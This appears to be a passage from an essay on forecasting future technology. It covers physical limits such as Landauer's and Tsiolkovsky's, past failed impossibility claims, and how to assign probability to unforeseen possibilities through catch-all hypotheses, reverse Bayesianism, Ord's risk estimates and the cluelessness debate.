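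Conventional silicon will probably stop well short of that. A transistor that used only the minimum energy would make too many errors, and charging the wires between transistors also takes energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best achievable efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, give or take a factor of five, or about 190 times the Rubin's peak. They cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the efficiency of graphics processors, and at that pace chipmakers would reach this ceiling in about 20 years. Landauer's limit itself is harder to reach. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) found that erasing silicon memory cells took more energy than the limit even with effectively unlimited time, because the experimenters could not start the cells in thermal equilibrium.

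A forecaster can apply Landauer's limit to machines that nobody can yet describe. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power. If a superintelligence used all of this power to run computers at 300 K, it could erase at most 7 × 10³³ bits a second. This bound is firm but rules out very little. Sharma calculates that even at an ordinary present-day efficiency, the same power would support about 2 × 10²⁵ operations a second, far more than people now use, and concludes that physical capacity doesn't currently limit machine computation.

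The limit also applies only to erasing information, which physicists took a long time to understand. In the 1950s many assumed that every step of a computation had to use about *kT* of energy. Landauer showed in 1961 that only discarding information does. He still thought that every useful computer had to discard it, because a machine that kept everything would fill up with intermediate results. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer could keep its intermediate results, copy the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to clear the rest without erasing it. If it runs slowly enough, such a computer can use as little energy per step as one likes. In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, Landauer (1994) wrote of the early work on such limits that "all of the first answers have been misleading". He admitted that his own assumption had been quite wrong and that he had needed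 months to accept Bennett's idea.

The minimum energy for erasing a bit has held up as a physical limit, but the supposed minimum for computing has not. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible machines from their estimate because these would require a substantial redesign. Other hardware may also avoid some of the energy use. For networks that compute by physically settling into a stable state, *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) reports a minimum energy that depends on memory rather than arithmetic.

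### Reaching orbit on paper

The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky supplied the best-known lower limit in 1903, when he published a study of space travel by rocket. A rocket speeds up by throwing exhaust backwards, and the total change in its speed is

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

where *v*ₑ is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ the rocket's mass with full tanks and *m*₁ its mass with empty ones. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km/s, and gravity and air resistance on the way up raise the total requirement to about 9.4 km/s. Burning hydrogen with oxygen can produce exhaust at about 4.4 km/s. The rocket therefore needs a mass ratio of

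*m*₀/*m*₁ = *e*^(9.4/4.4) ≈ 8.5

A rocket that weighs 100 tonnes on the ground can weigh no more than about 11.8 tonnes when it reaches orbit. If the tanks, engines and frame weigh a tenth as much as the propellant, they take up 8.8 tonnes and leave 3 for the payload. If they weigh 15% as much as the propellant, they come to 13.2 tonnes, which is over the limit, so the rocket can't reach orbit even without a payload.

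A designer who is unsure about those weights can use two stages and drop the first when it is empty. Each stage then has to supply only 4.7 km/s, which requires a mass ratio of 2.9. Even if the structure weighs 15% as much as the propellant, the same 100 tonnes on the ground can put about 6 tonnes into orbit. The conclusion that orbital flight is possible therefore holds even if the structural weight, the least certain number, is badly underestimated.

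A Fourmilab book review notes that Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build the engines, tanks or guidance systems. He could still show that physical law allowed such a rocket. His main work on multistage rockets came later, in 1929. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, 54 years after his original study, on a rocket that burned kerosene instead of hydrogen.

### Exploratory engineering

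The American engineer K. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, uses the term exploratory engineering for working out from known physical law what devices are possible before anyone can build them. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) gives the example of rockets. Early in the twentieth century, engineers understood the physics and could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure, and they lacked only the skills and equipment to make one.

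Ordinary engineers trim safety margins to compete on price and performance. An exploratory engineer only has to show that a design would work, and so can make each part several times stronger than the calculations require. The design may use only effects that experimenters have already measured. If two theories give different predictions for a part, the engineer plans for the worse result or leaves the part out. The engineer also chooses parts whose behaviour is easy to calculate, even over parts that would perform better. In *Nanosystems* (1992), for example, Drexler designed molecular machinery out of stiff, diamond-like material, largely because its behaviour is easier to compute than that of flexible molecules such as proteins. A design that follows these rules will usually be worse than what engineers eventually build.

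The method suits long-range questions because physical possibility does not change with time. Oxford Martin School's *The next technological revolution?* reports Drexler's premise that technology's potential has been the same throughout history. Radio was possible in the Stone Age, although nobody could have built a radio. Drexler also makes a stronger claim, which Edge's *Drexler's Law* records: "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law." This does not follow from the premise, because people may have no reason to build what is possible. Fourmilab's review gives the example of a particle accelerator around the equator, which engineers could probably build with unlimited money and a few decades.

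The method also does not give dates. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson praised *Nanosystems*, saying little in it was likely to be very wrong. He accepted that physical law allows manufacturing far beyond today's, but pointed out that technology could get there by growing at its current rate for a few more centuries or at a tenth of that rate for millennia. He guessed that engineers had come 10 to 30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book and had one to three centuries to go. At a constant pace, those percentages imply that roughly 60 to 240 years remain. Drexler expected a much more sudden arrival, and Hanson complained that Drexler had argued carefully that the technology was possible but had hardly argued that it would arrive so quickly. One of Hanson's readers replied that machine intelligence might do the remaining work faster, which may be right but does not follow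 from physics.

Costs are also hard to predict from physical law. An engineer can calculate how much energy and material a device would need, but its price also depends on wages, patents, failed prototypes and demand for other goods. For example, Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the mass of propellant a rocket needs to reach orbit, but it can't be used to estimate a space agency's budget.

### The dispute over molecular assemblers

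Drexler's most disputed lower limit concerned the assembler, a microscopic machine that would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into place one by one. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such a machine could never work.

Smalley had two objections to molecular assemblers. In a chemical reaction, the atom being moved interacts with several neighbours, and he thought an assembler would have to control all of them at once. Because its fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too thick for enough of them to fit in a space about a nanometre across. He called this the problem of fat fingers. The fingers would also be sticky, because their atoms would bond to the atom they were carrying and might not release it.

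Drexler and his colleagues replied that they had never proposed such fingers. Their tools would hold a molecule at one end and bring its reactive end to the right spot, where ordinary chemical forces would complete the bond. They pointed out that ribosomes in living cells already do something similar, building proteins by joining smaller molecules in an order that a strand of RNA specifies, without having to grip every atom.

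In a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes can do precise chemistry, but said that they need water and cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his assemblers would work in dry conditions, with machinery moving the molecules into place. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended, since they may react differently or not at all.

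In the same year, researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put another in its place, by mechanical contact alone. Sticky fingers are therefore not always a problem. But they moved one atom at a time on one material, and nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems would eventually become.

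Smalley did not derive an upper limit from physical law, and his first objections applied to a kind of assembler that Drexler did not have in mind. His later question about reactions was better, because a lower limit is only as reliable as its least certain step. Tsiolkovsky could calculate his exhaust speed from the measured heat of burning hydrogen. Drexler had good calculations for gears and bearings, but an assembler that can make a wide range of products needs a long list of reactions that work reliably in dry conditions, and chemists had tested very few of them. The ribosome is proof that molecular machines can build proteins to order, but much weaker evidence that they can build diamond.

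### Would a superintelligence's inventions look familiar?

Nielsen and Sanders argued from physical law that people can know something about what even a superintelligence would build. In the 1998 debate, Nielsen gave the example of faster-than-light signals. According to relativity, anyone who could send them could also send messages into the past, so we have good reason to think that no machine ever will. He also pointed out that known laws can imply limits nobody has noticed. In 1982 two groups of physicists found that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. So even without new experiments, people may learn more about what a superintelligence cannot do. Nielsen admitted that such limits were arguably not the most interesting ones, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future politics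 or economics.

Sanders went further and argued that the inventions themselves would look familiar. A superintelligence would have to get its energy from somewhere, such as sunlight, the heat of the Earth or nuclear fuel, and move it to where it was needed, probably through a branching network like our own grids and pipelines. If it used heat engines, they could not exceed the limit that the French engineer Sadi Carnot discovered in 1824:

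efficiency ≤ 1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot)

No heat engine running between steam at 850 K and surroundings at 300 K can turn more than 65% of the heat into work. A superintelligence could do better only by changing the temperatures or by not using a heat engine. Sanders suspected that any energy system a superintelligence built would be one humans had at least considered.

Carnot's limit applies to every heat engine because it does not depend on how the engine works, so a forecaster cannot use it to predict an engine's design. The air conditioner that baffled the eleventh-century reader obeys the same law. Physics gives good reason to expect that a superintelligence's power stations will take in energy from a real source and give off waste heat. But concluding that we have already thought of their design requires assuming that our list of designs is nearly complete.

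Yampolskiy quotes arguments from Arbital on both sides of whether physical law can bound future technology. One is that chemists know the rules of chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The other is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth century, so we should not assume we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

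The example of gold shows that a limit has to be worded carefully. Physicists at CERN reported in 2025 that lead nuclei narrowly missing one another in their accelerator had turned into gold, about 29 trillionths of a gram over several years. The alchemists' goal was therefore possible, but it is still true that chemical methods cannot achieve it.

New physical theories have so far had to agree with the old ones wherever experiments had tested the old ones well. Einstein's mechanics replaced Newton's, but at 9.4 km/s it changes a rocket's momentum by only about five parts in ten billion, so Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation still holds. A limit on future technology is therefore much more reliable if it concerns conditions that people have already studied, such as the temperatures in a power station, than if it concerns the inside of a neutron star.

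### Limits that failed

Several eminent people have wrongly declared things impossible. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave two reasons for such errors. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but does not accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons properly from the known facts but does not allow for an essential fact that is still undiscovered.

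Clarke's examples of failure of nerve include A. W. Bickerton, a chemist who argued in 1926 that nobody could ever shoot anything to the Moon. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape from the Earth, but that a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he considered, releases fewer than 1,500. Both figures were about right, but only the payload has to escape, not the fuel. The rocket equation, which shows how this is possible, had been published 23 years earlier.

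The French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people could learn the sizes, distances and motions of the stars but never their chemical composition. Astronomers could only look at stars, and he saw no way for that to reveal what they were made of. Joseph von Fraunhofer had already mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight, but nobody could explain them. In 1859, two years after Comte's death, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen found that each element produces its own pattern of lines, and astronomers were soon identifying elements in the stars. Comte's limit did not rest on any physical law. He knew of no method and concluded that none could exist, which is a failure of imagination in Clarke's sense.

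William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had a much better argument about the age of the Earth. In 1862 he assumed that it had started out molten and had been cooling ever since, as heat travelled outward through solid rock. If it began *T* degrees hotter than its present surface, its age is

*t* = *T*² / (π*κG*²)

where *κ* measures how quickly heat spreads through rock and *G* is how much warmer the ground gets with each metre of depth. Kelvin took *T* as about 3,900°C, *κ* as about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second and *G* as about 0.036°C per metre, which gives roughly 98 million years. He allowed a range of 20 to 400 million, and by 1897 he had narrowed it to between 20 and 40 million. The actual age is about 4.5 billion years.

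Kelvin's larger mistake was to treat the Earth's interior as solid rock that only conducts heat. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that if heat moved more easily deep inside the Earth, for example because the material there could flow, the planet might be billions of years old. People usually blame Kelvin's error on radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside and was unknown until 1896, but the geologist Philip England and colleagues argued in 2007 that adding this heat to Kelvin's solid Earth would hardly have changed his answer. The law of heat conduction Kelvin used was correct, and physicists already knew that flowing material carries heat. His error was closer to a failure of nerve, because he left a known effect out of his model and did not accept the consequence when Perry pointed it out.

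Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age, by contrast, did fail because of an undiscovered effect, nuclear fusion. He calculated that gravity could not have kept the Sun shining for much more than 100 million years. In 1862 he allowed for an exception, adding that the limit would not hold if there were sources of energy "now unknown to us", but he made much less of this in his later disputes with geologists.

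In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". His reasoning was sound for the method he had in mind. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts of energy, and the proton that caused it needed only about half a million. But only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus, so the experiment used about three million times as much energy as it released.

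Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way to avoid this loss. If a neutron could split a nucleus that released two more neutrons, those could split two more nuclei, and the reaction would continue without a beam. Like Rutherford, he knew of no element that would do this, but he considered what would be possible if one were found. Chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium at the end of 1938, and a team in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942. This too was a failure of imagination on Rutherford's part. He was right about the conservation of energy, but he spoke as though his incomplete list of nuclear reactions were complete.

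People remember experts' famous mistakes better than their dull successes, so only a statistical record could show how often experts go wrong. But these cases do show that a limit is fragile when it rests on a list of methods or effects, as Comte's, Kelvin's and Rutherford's did. By contrast, no inventor has built a working perpetual motion machine since the Paris Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine them. Conservation of energy, which physicists formulated some 70 years later, explains why no arrangement of wheels and magnets will work, including those nobody has tried.

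Sanders's claim about familiar inventions would have been half right about nuclear power. An engineer from 1890 visiting a nuclear power station would recognise the steam turbine and the generator, and could work out the maximum efficiency from the temperature of the steam. He would know that the heat had to come from somewhere, but he could not explain the reactor, because nothing in the chemistry of his time suggested a fuel that could release about three million times as much energy per kilogram as coal.

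## Assigning probability to possibilities nobody has thought of

An engineer in 1890 who tried to list every energy source for power stations might have written down coal, oil, gas, wind and falling water. If the probabilities he gave them for the next century added up to 100%, he left none for uranium. He could have reserved some probability for a source he had not thought of, but then he would have had to decide how much to reserve and what to do with it.

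### Reasoning from an incomplete list

The standard way of revising probabilities is called Bayesian. A Bayesian starts with a list of possibilities that exclude one another and include the truth, and gives them probabilities that add up to 100%. When some evidence *E* comes in, the probability of a hypothesis *H* becomes

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

Here P(*E* | *H*) is how likely the evidence would be if *H* were true. P(*E*) is the average of P(*E* | *H*) over the whole list, weighted by each hypothesis's probability. Leaving out a hypothesis can therefore distort every answer, including those about the hypotheses on the list.

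In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning about 38 arcseconds per century faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. Astronomers suggested an undiscovered planet close to the Sun, a cloud of dust or small bodies, or a slightly flattened Sun. Suppose one of them gave these explanations the invented probabilities below, and then a search during an eclipse found no planet.

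| Explanation | Before the search | Chance of finding no planet | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered planet | 60% | 10% | 14% |
| Dust or small bodies | 30% | 90% | 64% |
| Flattened Sun | 10% | 90% | 21% |

The astronomer is now twice as confident in the dust explanation as before, although nobody has found enough dust. The correct explanation was general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. If later observations counted against the dust, the astronomer would shift his confidence to the flattened Sun. He might notice that the results kept surprising him, but he could never conclude from the formula that his list was wrong.

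In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways of becoming better informed. A person can learn that something they had already considered is true, or they can think of something for the first time. Ordinary Bayesian theory covers the first case but not the second, which changes the list of possibilities itself. Decision theorists use the word "unawareness" for not having thought of a possibility, as opposed to being unsure how probable it is.

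### The catch-all hypothesis

An obvious way to fix an incomplete list of possibilities is to add a catch-all hypothesis, which says that something not on the list is true. The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony was an early advocate of this approach in *Scientific Inference* (1970).

Suppose the astronomer gives the catch-all 20% and reduces the other three in proportion, to 48%, 24% and 8%. To revise these figures after the failed search, he needs to know how likely the search was to fail if the truth was something nobody had thought of. If he puts that chance at zero, the probability of the catch-all drops to zero and that of the dust explanation rises to 64%. If he puts it at 100%, the catch-all rises to 37% and the dust explanation only to 40%. With hindsight he should have put the chance high, since relativity explains Mercury's motion without another planet, but nobody could have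 worked that out from the words "something else".

The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that anyone who wanted this number would have to predict the future course of science, which nobody can do if Popper was right. Salmon recommended comparing only the theories people have. The catch-all doesn't affect that comparison, because after the search the dust is 4.5 times as probable as the planet whatever number the astronomer chooses. Such a comparison is enough to decide which theory to test next, but an insurer or a government may also need to know how probable a theory is.

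The catch-all also shrinks if each new theory takes its probability from it. If relativity takes 15 of the astronomer's 20 percentage points, later theories have to share the remaining five. After a few discoveries he must either give new theories very low initial probabilities or add to the catch-all, and he has no rule for adding to it.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all is always well defined. To grasp "everything else", they argue, a person would need a complete set of possibilities from which to remove the listed ones, and it is hard to see how anyone could have access to such a set. They accept that people can hold beliefs about things they cannot state exactly, so they do not rule out catch-alls, but they deny that anyone has shown that rational people must use them.

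For many practical purposes this worry seems less serious. Two people in 1890 could have bet on whether a tenth of the world's electricity would one day come from a source not on a written list. Their heirs could have settled the bet without understanding how a reactor works, as long as they could tell that it was not burning coal. But the two people would have had no basis for setting the odds. Steele and Stefánsson mention a proposal by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin to base the probability of the catch-all on how often a person's awareness has turned out to be limited in the past.

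### Estimating novelty from things seen once

Statisticians have an exact version of this idea for some simple cases. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German codes during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose someone has made *N* observations and has seen *N*₁ kinds of thing exactly once. Then the Good–Turing estimate is

P(the next observation is of a new kind) ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

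In 1976 the statisticians Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted studied the vocabulary of Shakespeare's known works. These contain 884,647 words, of which 14,376 appear only once. The estimated chance that the next word in a newly found work would be absent from the known works is therefore 14,376 / 884,647, or about 1.6%. Nine years later the scholar Gary Taylor attributed to Shakespeare a 429-word poem in an Oxford library. At that rate the poem should contain about seven new words, and it contained nine. Many scholars still doubt that Shakespeare wrote it, and a count of new words cannot settle the matter, but the estimate was close even though it was based only on the known works.

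A count of things already seen can tell us something about unseen ones. If we shuffle all *N* observations into a random order, the last one is of a new kind only if its kind appears exactly once in the whole collection. *N*₁ of the observations meet this condition, so the chance that the last one is new is *N*₁ / *N*. If the next observation comes from the same source as the others, its chance of being new should be about the same.

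Inventions cannot be shuffled this way, because their order matters. Nobody could have built a nuclear reactor in 1850, since the discoveries it depends on came later. Each invention also changes what inventors try next. Inventors deliberately look for things that do not yet exist, and patent offices reject repeats of old inventions, whereas Shakespeare could reuse a word like "love" as often as he liked.

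The answer also depends on how the forecaster sorts inventions into kinds. If he counts the steam turbine, the gas turbine and the jet engine as three kinds, each appears once and the estimate is 100%. If he counts them all as turbines, no kind appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. People can settle most such questions about words with a dictionary, but they have no agreed way to classify inventions.

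A superintelligence would be a new source of inventions. Using the human record to estimate how often it would produce something new would be like applying Shakespeare's 1.6% rate of new words to a chemistry textbook. Even a correct estimate would cover only how often new kinds of invention appear, not how much they matter, and a single unfamiliar weapon could decide a war.

The method is more useful where the source stays the same for a while. Software testers can use it to estimate the chance that one more random test will reveal behaviour they have not seen, but they have to start again when somebody rewrites the program.

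### The record of unconceived theories

Since counting kinds of invention does not work, one can look instead at how often experts' lists of possibilities have left out the truth. The philosopher Kyle Stanford did this for scientific theories in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. Stanford argued that they have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported about as well as the ones they held, including some that scientists later accepted.

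Stanford's main cases come from the study of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin did not consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both grew from the same line of hereditary material, which the parent's body had merely passed on. August Weismann later developed such a theory. But he assumed that skin and muscle cells differ because they receive different parts of the material, and he overlooked the possibility that nearly every cell receives all of it and uses different parts.

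An older argument, which the philosopher Larry Laudan made famous in 1981, starts from the many successful theories that turned out to be false. Defenders of science can answer that today's theories are better. But Stanford's argument is about theorists, and today's theorists are less obviously better than Darwin was at imagining alternatives.

The leading reply is that science has changed. Far more people now look for alternatives, and they have better instruments and mathematics. Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that scientific work had grown so fast that at least 80% of it had been done since 1950, and that scientists had overturned hardly any of their best-supported theories in that time. On this view, Stanford's nineteenth-century cases come from a small and unrepresentative part of the record.

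Stanford answered that modern science may have become worse at finding radical alternatives even as it grew. Researchers depend on grants and the approval of other experts, which encourages them to work within accepted theories. He may be right about the incentives, but their effect is hard to measure. Fahrbach's evidence also covers too short a time to be decisive. Newton's theory of gravity lasted 228 years before Einstein replaced it, and for most of that time an observer could have said nobody had come close to overturning it.

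The historical record is a good reason for forecasters to give the catch-all more than a token probability when experts reach a conclusion by elimination, especially about things they cannot observe directly. Estimating that probability would also require counting the cases in which the experts' list did contain the truth, which historians have less reason to write about.

### When a new possibility turns up

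If the reserve was justified, sooner or later somebody will think of one of the missing possibilities. The forecaster then has to fit it in with the old ones. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that they called reverse Bayesianism. If *A* and *B* are possibilities that exclude each other and were already on the list, their relative odds should stay the same:

P⁺(*A*) / P⁺(*B*) = P(*A*) / P(*B*)

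where P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it.

Steele and Stefánsson explain the rule with the example of a trip to the cinema. Someone who does not know what film is showing thinks it must be a thriller or a comedy, and gives these probabilities of, say, 60% and 40%. Then she realizes that it could also be a drama. If she gives drama 25%, she should divide the remaining 75% into 45% for a thriller and 30% for a comedy, so that a thriller is still one and a half times as likely as a comedy. This seems sensible, since thinking of dramas gives her no reason to change how likely she considers a thriller relative to a comedy.

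The rule did not determine the 25%, since she could have given drama 5% or 90% and still kept the old odds. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that the rule only partly determines the new probabilities, and they add an assumption to narrow them down. For someone facing an unfamiliar technology, the probability given to the new possibility is often the most important number.

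Steele and Stefánsson mainly object that the old odds sometimes ought to change. In one of their cases, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would work late. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that the two are having an affair, a 15% chance that they are warm friends and a 5% chance that they are mere acquaintances. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him.

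He gives the party a probability of 50%, and assumes that only warm friends would plan one. If he divides the other 50% in the old proportions, his beliefs become:

| Relationship | Before | No party, after | Planning a party, after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affair | 80% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Warm friends | 15% | 7.5% | 50% | 57.5% |
| Acquaintances | 5% | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% |

An affair used to be more than five times as likely as a warm friendship, but now it is less likely. Karni and Vierø's rule would require it to stay more than five times as likely, which would be unreasonable. Steele and Stefánsson think physicists were in a similar position when Einstein proposed special relativity. Once they accepted the theory, they had to change their relative confidence in older ideas about how the measured speed of light would depend on the observer's motion.

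The man did keep the old odds on the assumption that there was no party, so one might try to save the rule in this weaker form. Steele and Stefánsson reply with a case where nothing new lies outside the old list. The cinema-goer again starts with thrillers and comedies, this time at 50% each. She realises that the film's language could be easy or difficult, which matters because it is in French or German and she speaks both badly. The owner is a simple man, so she thinks there is an 80% chance that the language is easy. If she gives thrillers 70% among easy films and 20% among difficult ones, the chance of a thriller becomes

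0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

It has risen from 50% to 60%, although she has only divided her old possibilities more finely and has learned nothing new about the cinema.

A defender of the rule could say that the person in the example already knew the owner and was just correcting her own careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that until she thought of the language level, she had no way to connect the owner's character with the kind of film. A defender could also split the change into two steps: she first adds the new possibility without altering the old odds, then learns something that alters them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens to her between these steps that would explain what she learns.

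Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani by dividing the process differently. A person must first work out how the new possibility changes the list, and only then extend probabilities to it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the original rule to discoveries that rule out something people had thought possible. Schipper (2025) considers someone who has several sets of probabilities in mind and acts on the set she trusts most. Even if she revises each set by Karni and Vierø's rule, the discovery can change which set she trusts most, so that she seems to an observer to break the rule.

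The rule still works when the new possibility does not affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. But a forecaster cannot check this for possibilities nobody has thought of. He may set aside 20% for them and assume that his other probabilities will shrink in proportion when one turns up, then find that it has reversed their order of likelihood.

### Considerations that reverse a plan

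Reversals of this kind are a particular problem for people who want to improve the very long-term future. Nick Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for an idea or argument that would change a plan's whole direction rather than just its details. Someone who has overlooked one may be working hard at something useless or harmful.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) contains an example. If a settled universe could support enormous numbers of happy people, every year of delay in settling it wastes an enormous amount of possible happiness, so speeding up technology seems urgent. But a catastrophe that prevented people from ever settling it would waste far more, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. He calculated that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Anyone who accepts his assumptions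 should therefore put safety before speed, and might even want to slow down a technology they had been trying to speed up.

A simple model shows how quickly undiscovered considerations can wear down confidence in a plan. Suppose *n* of them remain, and each has an independent chance *q* of reversing the verdict that stood before it. Today's verdict agrees with the final one if the number of reversals is even, and the chance of that is

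(1 + (1 − 2*q*)ⁿ) / 2

If one consideration is left and it has a 20% chance of reversing the current verdict, that verdict has an 80% chance of being right. With five such considerations left, the chance is 54%, and with 20 it is barely above 50%. If each has only a 5% chance of reversing the verdict, the chance with 20 left is 56%. In this model, the current verdict stays better than a coin toss as long as *q*, the chance that each consideration reverses it, is less than a half, but the margin can become extremely small. For real plans, nobody knows how many considerations are left or how likely each is to reverse the verdict, and they are unlikely to be independent or equally important.

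### Ord's estimate for unforeseen dangers

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, within the next hundred years. He gave unforeseen human-made risks a 1 in 30 chance, the same as engineered pandemics and a fifth of his total of 1 in 6. He gave artificial intelligence whose aims conflict with ours 1 in 10, and nuclear war 1 in 1,000.

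Ord supported the 1 in 30 with a historical thought experiment rather than a formula. If somebody in 1930 had asked leading scientists to list the existential risks of the next century, he argued, they would have missed most of the human-made dangers in his book. Nuclear weapons were 15 years away, and nobody had yet discovered the neutron. Ord saw no sign that people were discovering or creating new risks more slowly, and human power was still growing quickly. He concluded that unforeseen risks were likely to appear and that some could be substantial. He warned that his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which would put this one between 1 in 10 and 1 in 90.

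The estimate combines two judgements, the probability that a serious danger missing from today's lists will appear and the probability that such a danger will end in catastrophe. Probabilities of 80% and 4% give roughly 1 in 30, but so do 33% and 10%. The example of 1930 is decent evidence for the first judgement but poor evidence for the second, because none of the dangers those scientists would have missed has yet destroyed humanity's prospects, and people still disagree about how close any of them came.

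Ord's category of unforeseen risks is hard to test, as catch-all categories usually are. It is hard to know what a forecaster should observe in the next decade if the true figure is 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 300. When somebody identifies a new danger, it is listed separately, and the remaining unforeseen risk could be smaller, because the list is now longer, or larger, because the discovery shows how incomplete the list was. Leaving the category out would still be worse, because that amounts to giving it a probability of zero. If Ord's figure is even roughly right, protection that works against many different disasters deserves more money than a list of known dangers would suggest.

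### Whether altruists can still compare their options

Ord estimated only dangers. Someone choosing between two ways of helping the world would also need to allow for unforeseen benefits and unforeseen ways that trying to help could backfire. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that this is impossible for impartial altruists, who give weight to everyone an action affects, however distant in space or time.

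According to DiGiovanni, impartial altruism gives people grounds to prefer one action to another only if they have reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give that action a higher expected value. They have no such reason if they understand the consequences too coarsely. He argues that their understanding is that coarse for effects on the whole future, which could depend on how superintelligence develops, what happens after people settle space, and perhaps dealings with other universes. He concludes that impartial altruism does not favour any action over any other.

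DiGiovanni represents the value of an action by a range instead of a single number. Suppose that funding project A could be anywhere from 3 units worse to 5 units better than funding project B, depending on how one fills in the unknown details. He thinks that picking any single number from this range, such as the midpoint of 1 unit better, is arbitrary, because nothing in the evidence favours that way of filling in the details over many others. Since A is better on some reasonable assumptions and worse on others, he says people should suspend judgement.

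This differs from thinking the two projects are equally good. If they were exactly equal, a small extra benefit from A would make A better. But when A's advantage over B ranges from −3 to 5, adding 0.1 shifts the range to −2.9 to 5.1, and A could still be better or worse.

DiGiovanni does not apply this to everyday choices. People can trust their judgement when they understand how an action produces its effects and have a record of success in similar situations, as when a doctor treats an infection. He also thinks honesty, compassion and other values that do not depend on total consequences can still guide people when impartial altruism cannot.

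In August 2026, the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) gathered nearly 30 essays about the argument. The forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them chose their work for its effects on the distant future.

A common reply is that the unknown consequences cancel out. If people have no idea whether an action's unforeseen effects are good or bad, they can count them as zero and compare actions by their known effects. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of the effects is different from knowing that they balance exactly. He adds that discovering a new consequence should change people's beliefs about those still undiscovered, so they can no longer assume that the rest cancel out. Balance could still have been the right assumption beforehand, just as a fair coin has even odds until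 somebody looks at it. But altruists have already discovered many consequences, and he seems right that they can no longer claim to know nothing about whether the rest tend to be good or bad.

Other critics argue that people should still make a best guess. DiGiovanni cites the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that unawareness is no more of a challenge to expected value than ordinary uncertainty is, because in both cases people lack information but can still weigh what might happen. He replies that a person who is merely uncertain can state precisely which outcomes they are weighing, while an unaware person cannot. This difference is real, though it may be one of degree. The doctor cannot describe every possible consequence of curing a patient either, and few people would accept that as a reason not to compare treatments.

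Adam Elga gave a practical argument for single probabilities in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose a person's probability that it will rain tomorrow is no more definite than "between 10% and 80%", and somebody offers her two bets, one after the other:

| Bet | If it rains | If it stays dry | Range of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | lose £10 | win £15 | −£5 to £12.50 |
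| Second | win £15 | lose £10 | −£7.50 to £10 |

Each bet looks good at one end of her range and bad at the other, so she seems free to refuse both. But anyone who accepts both wins £5 whether or not it rains. A person with any single probability of rain would accept at least one of them. Elga concludes that something is wrong with beliefs that permit her to turn down a guaranteed £5.

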